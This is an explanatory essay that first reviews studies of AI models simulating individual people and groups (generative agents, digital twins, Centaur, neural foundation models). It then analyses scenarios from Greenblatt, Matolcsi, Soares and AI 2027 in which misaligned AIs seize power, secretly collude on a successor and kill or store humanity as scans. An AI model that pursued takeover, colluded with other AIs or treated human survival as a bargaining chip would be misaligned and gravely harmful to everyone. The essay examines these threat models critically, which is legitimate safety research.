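For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer talked with each participant for about two hours about their life and opinions. Participants also answered the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, and played economic games for real money. They repeated the survey and the games two weeks later.

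The researchers have since rerun their simulations with a recent language model, Claude Opus 5.5. They gave it information about one person at a time, told it to imitate that person, and counted how often it chose the same survey answer as the person. They never showed it the answer it had to predict.

| Basis for the prediction | Same answer as the person |
|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% |
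| Demographic facts such as age, race and politics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answer two weeks later | 79.5% |

The best agents score 92% (72.8 divided by 79.5), but this overstates how closely they copy people, because guessing the most common answer for everybody scores 75% by the same measure. The agents cover about two-thirds of the distance between that guess and people's own consistency, which is still impressive for a program given one transcript and some survey answers.

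The agents inferred some of their answers. The transcripts explicitly contained the answer to only about one question in ten, and provided some basis for inferring it in about four in ten. For example, someone who mentions being a full-time student probably has no supervisor at work.

### Digital twins and unfamiliar questions

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) ran a harder test in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They started from *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a public dataset of about 2,000 Americans' answers to more than 500 questions on personality, reasoning, economic preferences and other subjects. They created a "digital twin" of each person by giving a language model all of that person's answers. Then they invited the people back for 19 new studies, and 1,784 took part. The twins answered the same questions, on topics such as hiring algorithms and sharing misinformation.

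The researchers divided the gap between the person's answer and the twin's by the length of the scale, then subtracted the result from one to get the accuracy. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or about 0.83. They also calculated the correlation across people, which shows whether the twins of people who gave high answers gave high answers too. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 means a perfect one.

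| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |
| None | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| All 500 answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |

The twins were no more accurate with the 500 answers than with 14 demographic facts, since a difference of 0.002 could easily be chance. The 500 answers did improve the correlation, but a correlation of 0.2 means that the twins' responses account for only about 4% of the variation between people (0.2² = 0.04). The twins also varied less than real people on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and they tended to give facts that their human counterparts didn't know.

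Park and colleagues' agents probably did better mainly because of the questions they were asked. The best agents predicted a person's attitudes from that person's other attitudes, while the twins were tested on studies unlike anything in their data. The newer language model may also have helped, although Peng and colleagues got no improvement from replacing GPT-4.1 with GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro. Low average error can be misleading in either kind of test. In *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026), which tested predictions of people's personality scores, many models had low errors because their predictions stayed close to typical scores.

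### Why groups are easier to predict

Suppose people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, with an average of m and a typical spread of 1.5 points. One person's answer is

y_i = m + d_i

where d_i is how far person *i* differs from the average. A model that knows only m will typically miss an individual by 1.5 points. In a group of n people picked at random, the personal differences mostly cancel out, and the group's average differs from m by only about 1.5/√n. For 900 people that is 0.05 points, so the same model is 30 times as accurate about the group without knowing anything about its members.

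The model still has to estimate m accurately. The twins' average answer was typically 0.35 standard deviations away from the human average. Peng and colleagues note that this is about the error you'd expect from asking only ten people.

Predicting the effect of an experiment can be easier still. If a model makes every simulated participant slightly too agreeable, the error disappears when we subtract one group's average from another's. In *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues had GPT-4 simulate the participants in 70 American survey experiments. The predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real ones, at least as high as human forecasters achieved. The predicted sizes can still be badly wrong. In five experiments that Park and colleagues ran, their best agents ranked the effects well but typically predicted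 effects about five times too large.

Models can also learn from published statistics alone how groups differ. *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (Imam, 2026) describes a model trained on survey results from about 40 countries. In new rounds of familiar opinion surveys, it correctly predicted the direction of differences between a group and its country 84% of the time, compared with 77% for a simpler statistical model. Imam's company sells a product that uses the model, but he also reports that general-purpose AI models did equally well on these surveys and better on new questions.

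A model can predict a group's behaviour well and still be almost useless for predicting what each person in it will do. In *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) reanalysed 12 experiments with the Twin-2K-500 twins. One experiment tested how the framing of a choice changes people's answers, and the effect was 0.76 standard deviations in humans and 0.94 in their twins. But among people who saw the same version of the experiment, the correlation between their answers and their own twins' answers was 0.003, so knowing a twin's answer barely helped predict that person's.

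Wang and colleagues also calculated how many human participants the twins could replace. If ρ is the correlation within each version, even an unlimited supply of twins can reduce the variance of an estimate by a fraction of at most about ρ². The highest ρ in the 12 experiments was 0.26, which makes using the twins equivalent to adding about 7% more participants. The median ρ was 0.028, equivalent to adding less than 0.1%. These twins used a small 2025 model. In a further test on how American partisans see each other, newer models improved some results but didn't reliably reduce the number of humans needed.

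### What this leaves for an emulation to add

An AI predicting how a city's residents will react to a closed metro line has little reason to emulate them. Emulation would help more in predicting one person, and the survey results give a rough idea of how much.

A faithful emulation of someone, made at the first survey and asked the same questions once, might match her answers about as often as she matched them herself two weeks later. That would be 79.5%, about 7 points better than the best agent. It could do better if the AI asked it many times and took the commonest answer, because some of people's inconsistency is random. Suppose every question has two options and a person gives her usual answer with probability p each time. Two of her answers then agree with probability

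p² + (1 − p)² = 0.795

which makes p about 0.88. A prediction of her usual answer would be right 88% of the time, about 16 points better than the agent. Real survey questions often have more than two options, so this is only a rough guide. Still, the ten-point advantage in the invented example of the official and the power station is plausible for ordinary attitudes, and on unfamiliar questions the advantage could be much larger.

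The surrogate is much cheaper, though. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and the first round of surveys and games, while scanning a brain to emulate it would cost billions of dollars and kill the person.

Longer interviews might do little to close the gap. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each transcript, the interview agents' accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. In the economic games, people's choices differed from their own choices two weeks later by 0.21 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. Guessing the sample average for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and the agents with both interviews and survey answers did no better, at 0.29. This suggests that something stable about how generous or trusting people are was missing from what they said, or that the model failed to detect it.

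An emulation would presumably include it. But watching someone play a few games might reveal it too, and would leave her alive.

### Centaur

Centaur is a language model trained to predict people's choices in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) collected more than ten million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments, including gambling, memory and learning tasks. They wrote each experiment out as text and trained Llama, an existing language model, to predict the choices. This took about five days on one AI chip, but Meta had already used far more computation to train Llama.

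The researchers kept back a tenth of the participants for testing. Centaur read the instructions and what a participant had done so far, then gave a probability for each possible next choice. The geometric mean of the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices was about 64%, compared with 57% for psychologists' specialised models and 56% for Llama without the extra training. It beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also did well on some tasks it hadn't trained on, including a version of a familiar game with magic carpets instead of spaceships.

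Critics doubt that Centaur has learned how people think. In *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, Liu and Ding (2025) removed the instructions from four tasks, or replaced them with an instruction to always choose the letter J. Centaur should then have failed to predict people who had followed the real instructions, but it still beat the specialised models on all four tasks. On two of them, it did so even when it was given only the sequence of earlier choices. Liu and Ding infer that it relies on patterns in the answers, such as people's tendency to repeat or alternate their choices. Centaur did predict better with the original instructions, so it was using them to some extent. Bowers and his colleagues found its short-term memory and reaction times quite unlike a human's (University of Bristol, *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'*).

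*Not Even Wrong* (2025) concludes that Centaur is on the way to a model of behaviour without cognition. That is a serious objection for a psychologist who wants a theory of the mind, but it might not matter to an AI that only needs to predict people. Liu and Ding's result should be a bigger problem for such an AI, because a habit of repeating choices predicts people well only until their circumstances change, and an unprecedented offer from the AI would change those circumstances.

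Centaur also isn't a model of any particular person, since its only information about a participant is their behaviour earlier in the same experiment. Peng and colleagues' twins did worse when built on Centaur than on GPT. The researchers suggest that the cause may be Centaur's older Llama base model or the unfamiliar format.

### Models that copy a brain's responses

Some surrogates learn from brain activity instead of behaviour. They copy how a brain responds, but not the parts that produce the response.

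The best-known example, from *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types* (Wang, Fahey and colleagues, 2025), predicts activity in the visual cortex of mice. The team recorded about 135,000 neurons in 14 mice while the animals watched videos, then trained an artificial neural network on 15 hours of recordings from eight of the mice. The network receives the video along with the mouse's eye position, running and pupil size. A large shared core turns these inputs into visual features, and a small set of weights for each neuron converts the features into a prediction of its activity.

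To model a new mouse, the team kept the core and trained only the smaller parts. With less than 30 minutes of recordings from each new mouse, the typical correlation between predicted and real activity exceeded 0.65, on a scale adjusted so that a perfect model would score 1. Models trained from scratch on a single mouse needed more than an hour. The network also predicted responses to moving dots and other artificial patterns, though it had trained only on natural videos.

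As with the rules for an emulation, most of the learning happens once, and each new individual needs much less. Recording also leaves the mouse alive. But the network doesn't reproduce the mouse's wiring, and it outputs neural activity, not actions. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* (2026) examined the network's internals and found that it processes visual input differently from a mouse, so it is only a "partial digital twin". *Beyond Neural Activity Prediction* (2026) compared several such models and also found that accurate predictions don't fully reveal how a model represents visual input.

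Human versions use brain scanners, which can't distinguish single neurons. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (2026) describes TRIBE v2, which was trained on over 1,000 hours of fMRI scans of 720 people. It predicts brain responses to films, sounds and text, even for people it has no recordings of. Adeli (2026), in *Noema*, introduces a model that can estimate how the rest of the visual brain would respond if activity in one region changed.

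These projects have little data on any one person. TRIBE v2 had about an hour and a half of data per person on average. A Stanford project plans to collect about 14,000 hours from roughly 100 people over five years, or about 140 hours each, according to The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026). That data might show how much individual detail a scanner can pick up without harming anyone. Andreas Tolias, who led the mouse study, told Stanford Medicine (2025) that he expects there will eventually be "digital twins of at least parts of the human brain".

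Neuroscientists disagree about whether such models will explain the brain. *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (The Transmitter, 2026) reports an exchange on this between Bing Brunton, whose team made the digital sphinx, and Patrick Mineault. A model may not need to explain the brain to predict people, but one that only matches a brain's responses to films has none of the person's memories or plans.

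### Mathematics without a copied mathematician

Purpose-built AI needs even less information about the brain when its task isn't to predict a human. On 2 December 2026 Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. According to *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), published by Matemáticas y sus fronteras, the paper gives a counterexample, and a formal version of the argument passed computer proof checkers. Andreas Maier (2026), in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2*, describes an AI-generated proof, released by OpenAI in late November, that multiplying two very large n-by-n grids of numbers takes about n^2.25 arithmetic operations and no fewer. Many researchers had expected about n².

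In Hanson's scenario, an employer who wanted results like these would scan a brilliant mathematician and run thousands of copies. The AI systems that produced these results learned a great deal from human writing, but nobody scanned a mathematician's brain to build them. This is strong evidence that even very difficult intellectual work doesn't require emulation. The evidence is strongest for problems like these, where a computer can check the answer, and weaker for work such as advising a government, where a mistake may take years to show.

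## Scenarios in which an AI keeps people as scans or emulations

Even if surrogates and purpose-built AI can do everything an AI needs, it might still keep people because doing so would take so little. By the memo's figures, an AI that had captured the Sun's output could emulate everybody on three parts in ten billion of it. A motive too weak to affect most of its decisions might then be enough. The people who debate this usually start with an AI that has seized power and will kill everyone by expanding its industry unless something stops it. Soares defends that starting point for a truly indifferent AI in his post *But why would the AI kill us?*

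### What a month's delay costs

Ryan Greenblatt estimated in Redwood Research's September 2025 notes on AI takeover that keeping people physically alive would probably take well under a billionth of the resources AIs could ultimately reach. Keeping people only as uploads might take about a trillionth. Very little of what physical survival requires is food or electricity. Most of the loss comes from delay, because the AI has to move people into shelters before its factories make the Earth uninhabitable. This probably delays its expansion into space by less than a month.

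Delay matters because the expansion of the universe keeps carrying galaxies out of reach. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, cites a calculation by the philosopher Toby Ord that each year of delay loses about three galaxies, or one part in five billion of everything reachable. A month's delay would lose a quarter of a galaxy, or one part in 60 billion, and a delay of about two days would lose a trillionth of the total. If alien civilisations are expanding towards us, the AI would lose more by waiting, but Matolcsi puts the loss at no more than one part in 100 million per year.

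These fractions are small only for a patient AI without close rivals. Greenblatt notes that an AI might care much more about the near future than the distant one, or might be racing other AIs and unable to accept any delay. It might also have a tiny preference for keeping people but never act on it, just as human organisations often fail to do things that take few resources but matter little to them.

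In the discussion under his post, Greenblatt largely withdrew the thousandfold difference between bodies and uploads, which would otherwise be a reason to expect uploads. He thought rounding people up to scan them would delay the AI about as much as keeping them alive in their bodies. Giving the survivors a whole star later would add almost nothing to what the AI gives up. He also said his numbers would change little if he counted every upload made without informed consent as a death, so he apparently expects most survivors to keep their bodies. His estimates are therefore better evidence that an AI might keep people than that it would emulate them.

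### How Greenblatt gets to half of humanity

Greenblatt guesses that if misaligned AIs take over, about half of the people alive will die on average, and that there is about a 25% chance of human extinction. Most of the calculation concerns industrial expansion. He gives an 85% chance that the AIs would have at least a small motive to keep people alive, either because they care or because someone else would reward them. He puts the chance that a small motive wouldn't be enough at 20%, then lowers it to about 15% because the motive might be much stronger. The chance that people are protected is then

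0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.72

and he raises it slightly because some AIs may not want to expand quickly. That leaves about a 25% chance that expansion kills a large fraction of people, including a 15% chance that it kills everyone.

He adds a 4% chance of extinction because the AIs actively want to kill people or change them beyond recognition, and 5% because killing everyone helps the AIs seize or keep power. Those figures add up to roughly 25%. In the other 75% of cases he expects about 35% of people to die, many of them in the takeover itself, so the average share of people killed is

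0.25 + 0.75 × 0.35 ≈ 0.51

The arithmetic is sound, but none of the inputs comes from data. The calculation is most useful for showing which guesses affect the result. If the chance of a small motive were 50% instead of 85%, the chance that people are protected would fall from 72% to about 43%.

Greenblatt later put the chance that AIs would themselves care enough to spend more than a ten-billionth of their resources on people at about 35%. He put the chance that trade would supply the motive at 75%, provided the AIs care about the unusual kind of trade involved and nobody offers them more for something else. If the two were independent, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.65 × 0.25, or 84%, almost exactly his original figure, though he acknowledged that they are correlated. Without trade the chance would be 35%, so his optimism depends mostly on bargains with parties nobody has ever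 observed. He had also become somewhat more pessimistic and put the chance that expansion kills more than half of humanity at perhaps 35%.

The economist James Miller relies on a similar hope. In *Will Artificial Superintelligence Kill Us?* (2023), he put humanity's chance of survival at 10% to 40% and said the best prospect was that even unaligned AIs might see a practical benefit in preserving people. Agreement between two such forecasters would add little confidence, because they draw on the same few arguments.

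### Does caring slightly buy anything?

The main objection in the replies to Redwood Research's post is that an AI can care slightly about people and still spend nothing on them. One commenter gave the example of a shopper who values a peach at $5 and an apple at $0.05, and who spends the whole fruit budget on peaches rather than putting 1% of it toward apples.

Suppose an AI values each galaxy it turns into computers at 1,000 points and the survival of humanity at 1 point. It can expand at once, or it can take a month to build shelters and lose a quarter of a galaxy.

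| Option | Points from people | Points lost through delay | Net |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expand at once | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Build shelters first | 1 | 250 | −249 |

This AI would prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, but it lets them die. To save them, it would have to value them more than the quarter of a galaxy (about 25 billion stars) it would give up, even though that is a tiny share of its future wealth.

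Suppose a different AI reserves a billionth of whatever it has for humanity. By Ord's figures, it can reach about 15 billion galaxies, so it reserves about 15 for people. It needs only a quarter of one galaxy for the shelters, so it builds them, and it would still do so if it discovered that the universe was ten times larger.

Greenblatt means the second kind of caring, and thinks it is fairly natural. He says that even people with quite utilitarian views probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy, or exterminate aliens for their planet when leaving them alone would take so little. His critics replied that this generalises from a single example, humans, and that an AI trained to pursue goals efficiently has no obvious reason to reserve a share of its resources for things it barely wants. One argued that such a habit would make an advanced mind much less capable in general.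 Greenblatt answered that an AI might have goals about how it treats existing beings as well as how it finally arranges matter.

Both kinds of caring are coherent, so the dispute is about which kind training produces. Human behaviour shows that a mind that evolved among other people can have the reserving kind, but it doesn't show how often AIs would have it.

A slight preference for preserving people is also less likely to succeed if the plan takes many steps. The commenter who wrote about peaches imagined an AI that sometimes chooses its less favoured option. If it chooses the option that preserves people 10% of the time, and the plan needs five such choices in a row, it completes the plan once in 100,000 attempts. The AI could avoid this by committing itself at the start, but it would need a motive to do that too.

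An AI that devoted some resources to people might still not keep existing people. Another commenter pointed out that people who would like a pet are sometimes content with a plush toy. Similarly, an AI that slightly liked humans might be satisfied with a few designed humans or with surrogates. Only a preference about existing people, or about what they want for themselves, would rule this out.

If the AI measures everything in computation, however, even a slight preference for existing people strongly favours emulations over bodies. One reply assumed that advanced computers could perform at least 10³⁵ operations per second for each kilogram of matter, and that a person needs about eight tonnes of matter to live in minimal comfort. Made into a computer, those eight tonnes could perform 8 × 10³⁸ operations per second, enough for about 8 × 10²⁰ emulated people at the memo's figure of 10¹⁸ operations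 per second each. Nobody knows how to build such a computer, but an AI that had one would give up far more computation by keeping someone's body alive than by running an emulation of them.

### Buyers for stored people

An AI that cares nothing for humans might keep them to sell. If it expands for long enough, it may meet aliens, or AIs that aliens built, and some of them might pay for humans out of kindness or curiosity. Soares thinks an AI would replace living trading partners, but stored people would be goods, so they wouldn't have to work well enough to justify their upkeep.

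Suppose storing everyone takes a trillionth of an AI's resources, and the AI sees a 1% chance of meeting a buyer. Storage is worthwhile if the buyer would pay more than 100 times that amount, or one ten-billionth of the AI's resources. More possible buyers improve the odds, which is why a critic of Greenblatt thought trade would favour scans over living people. An AI with scans can revive people for a buyer who wants them free, build them a zoo, or give untouched copies to a collector. A buyer who insisted on people who had lived without interruption would refuse the scans, but the critic thought such a specific demand would be rare. Greenblatt replied that buyers motivated by concern for humans would probably pay the AI not to do things that humans consider as bad as death.

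The AI might invent people and pass them off as scans. Miller, Häggström and colleagues suggest in a 2023 letter to a future AI that aliens may be able to tell a civilisation's survivors from people created recently, perhaps because they have picked up our radio signals. Checking would be difficult, since most people's memories were never broadcast. An AI that expected its alien buyers not to check carefully could skip the scanning.

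In acausal trade, two agents who can't communicate each do something the other wants, because each can predict how the other would respond. An AI might keep humans alive because it expects that a distant civilisation, having worked out that AIs like this one would do so, is making something there that the AI values. The AI never receives what the civilisation makes or learns whether it was made. It must therefore care about what happens in places it can't causally affect, and reason about its choices in a way that many decision theories reject.

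### Matolcsi's offer of ten planets

Matolcsi tries to turn this into a concrete bargain. He asks people to plan for a future in which humanity has spread across much of the universe after building an AI that shares its values. People would then run many simulations of civilisations about to build powerful AI, realistic enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over. If the simulated AI spares its humans, the simulators reveal themselves and give it ten planets in the real universe. If it harms them, it can expect at most a computer to run on.

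An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell whether it is in one of these simulations. Sparing people means giving up one planet if it isn't, and gaining ten if it is. Matolcsi requires the AI to rewrite its own code so that it will leave humans free on Earth for at least a billion years, and to do this before it becomes clever enough to find out whether it is in a simulation. This partly answers Yudkowsky and Soares, who argue in *AIs Won't Keep Their Promises* that a superintelligence has no practical reason to keep its word once nobody can punish it, because Matolcsi's AI would bind itself while it was still unsure.

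His offer treats emulations as second best. If the AI kills everyone but saves their uploads and runs them, he would pay two planets, provided the uploads have experiences like those of living people. He mentions no payment for scans that the AI merely stores. If q is the AI's probability that it is in a simulation, and running the uploads uses a negligible part of a planet, its expected gains in planets are

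keep people in their bodies: 10q − (1 − q)

run them as uploads: 2q

| Probability of being in a simulation | Bodies | Uploads |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | −0.45 | 0.10 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| 50% | 4.50 | 1.00 |

An AI that counted only planets would keep people as uploads if q were below one in nine, and in bodies if it were higher. An AI that accepted the bargain might therefore emulate everyone because it thought the simulators probably didn't exist. The simulators could shift this threshold by changing the terms they offered.

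The scheme would itself create many simulated humans. Matolcsi would prefer them to have no experiences, or to be played by willing actors from outside the simulation. If neither worked without alerting the AI, he would give the simulated humans an afterlife good enough that they were eventually glad to have existed.

### Soares's objections

Soares doubts that the survivors would have enough to offer. He uses the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which history keeps splitting into branches. We may be uncertain whether humanity will succeed even though nearly all the branches from today fail. If success required 75 lucky quantum events, each with even odds, only one branch in 2⁷⁵, or about 4 × 10²², would survive. The survivors could reach fewer stars than that, so they couldn't give up even one star for each branch that failed.

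Matolcsi answered that the civilisations making the offer needn't have split off from ours today. An AI only has to believe that some civilisations roughly like ours succeed and would make the same offer. Soares replied that widening the group also adds more doomed civilisations to rescue. That is a serious problem only if successes are extremely rare in the wider group as well. Nobody knows what proportion succeed, but if it were one in a thousand, each success would have 999 failures to rescue. At ten planets per rescue, that comes to 9,990 planets, a trivial amount for a civilisation with billions of galaxies.

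Soares also objected that the survivors wouldn't know what to offer, since one AI might want paperclips and another gold obelisks. Matolcsi thinks simulation avoids this, because the simulators can see what each simulated AI wants and reward it accordingly. Soares still objects that the survivors might prefer to use their planets for something else. Matolcsi promises to contribute personally if he lives to see that future, and expects others to join him.

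Two other commenters questioned the value of such promises. Buck Shlegeris advised against committing to the scheme because acausal trade could be dangerous, and recommended promising only to think about it later. Wei Dai argued that people today have no way to bind their future selves, and compared the promise to a child's vow to spend all his adult money on comic books. Matolcsi replied that an adult might well honour a childhood vow to spend a hundred-millionth of his money that way. But he admitted that he wanted the commitment because he feared that his future self, no longer in danger, would decide the deal was a waste of planets.

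Lucius Bushnaq pointed out that an AI that had conquered the universe could also run simulations, creating huge numbers of simulated young AIs that suffer no penalty for killing people. A young AI would then be more likely to be in one of these than in a simulation that rewards mercy. Matolcsi answered that the size of the reward is what matters, and that some humans would give far more than one planet to save the Earth, while an AI that only wants planets wouldn't outbid them. Soares agreed that the number of simulations doesn't matter to the argument, and took this as a reason to stop talking about bamboozling anyone.

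After these exchanges, the bargain still isn't clearly impossible. But it requires an AI that takes seriously the possibility that it is in a simulation, can't settle the question by investigation, thinks generous simulators are more likely than hostile ones, and hasn't already killed people to seize power. Matolcsi accepts that the bargain might fail at several of these points.

### Letters to a future AI

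Miller, Häggström and colleagues (2023) wrote *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, an open letter to future AIs that argues for preserving humanity. They warn the AI that it might be in a simulation, that its makers might have set a trap, and that aliens might judge it by how it treated humans. They also argue that as it learns much more, it may discover a use for people that it can't foresee. If the AI is determined to kill everyone anyway, they ask it to make sure first that it can bring people back.

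An AI could meet that last request with little more than good scans, so making it concedes a lot to an AI that wants to keep the option without keeping the people. Chakrabarti (2025) revised the letter and extended the request to the Earth's ecosystem. He adds that humans would be useful data if the AI ever met another evolved species, which is also a reason to keep records and perhaps a few samples.

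A commenter on the 2023 letter replied in the role of an AI that wants only to make squiggles. This AI would keep people while it was unsure of its plans, but it expected to work out the best strategy soon and then have no use for them. If an AI had kept people only as stored data, it could delete them even more easily. Another reader worried that an AI persuaded by such arguments to preserve people would have no reason to make their lives worth living.

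### The brain scans in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027*, a well-known scenario that Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues published in April 2025, includes mass brain scanning. American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1, that serves their own goals. In one of the scenario's two endings, Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030 because people are in the way of its factories. Robots then scan the victims' brains, "placing copies in memory for future study or revival". The ending also describes a memory bank that holds brain scans and genomes of humans and other species.

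This ending describes only the storage of scans, though people sometimes remember it as one in which the AI uploads humanity. "Revival" is one possible future use of the scans, but the story doesn't describe the AI reviving anyone. Meanwhile, the AI fills office-like environments with bioengineered creatures that spend their days approving of its work and are related to humans roughly as corgis are to wolves. So in this story, even an AI with some desire for human company or approval gets it from a designed substitute.

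The scenario also assumes technology that nobody has. Most of the victims die within hours, far too quickly for any scanning method in the memo. Consensus-1 would need a much faster scanner or a way to preserve billions of brains before they decayed.

Kokotajlo and Lifland describe the scenario as roughly the single course of events they consider most likely, and *AI 2027* explains that its writers built it by repeatedly asking "what would happen next". This method helps check whether a story is consistent and exposes its assumptions, but it can't show that a particular detail is probable. A story with 20 steps, each 80% likely to follow from the last, has about a 1% chance of happening in full. Brain scanning could also happen in many other futures, so it might be more probable than the scenario as a whole. Including brain scanning in the scenario shows only that informed people found it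 plausible that an indifferent AI would keep the data.

### Whether a stored person has survived

Storing everyone's scan at three petabytes each would take about 25 yottabytes, which is over a thousand times the world's digital storage today but very little for an AI that had industrialised the solar system. Running everyone would take continuous power, and the AI would need a much better reason to do it. A commenter pointed out to Greenblatt that an AI which had uploaded people could leave them paused. Greenblatt agreed that a paused upload nobody ever restarts is dead, but added that running some uploads would take so few resources on a cosmic scale that he would expect the AI to do it if it had any motive. That is true of an AI that reserves a share of its resources for people, but the AI that values galaxies at 1,000 points each would leave them paused.

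A stored scan gives a person at most a chance of survival. Neuroscientists surveyed by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues gave a median estimate of 40% that a well-preserved brain could be emulated. Suppose there is also a 10% chance that the AI or a buyer would ever run the emulation. The person's chance of waking up would then be about 4%, and lower if their brain had begun to decay. Chalmers takes seriously the possibility that a destructive scan kills the original and creates a twin. Anyone who believes this would put their own chance of survival at zero, even if the emulation were certain to be run.

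Waking up might not be good for the person. An AI studying them could run experiments for an hour and then delete them, and a buyer might want to put them on display. One reader of Greenblatt's post guessed that many people, especially religious ones, would find being uploaded and traded to aliens more frightening than an ordinary death.
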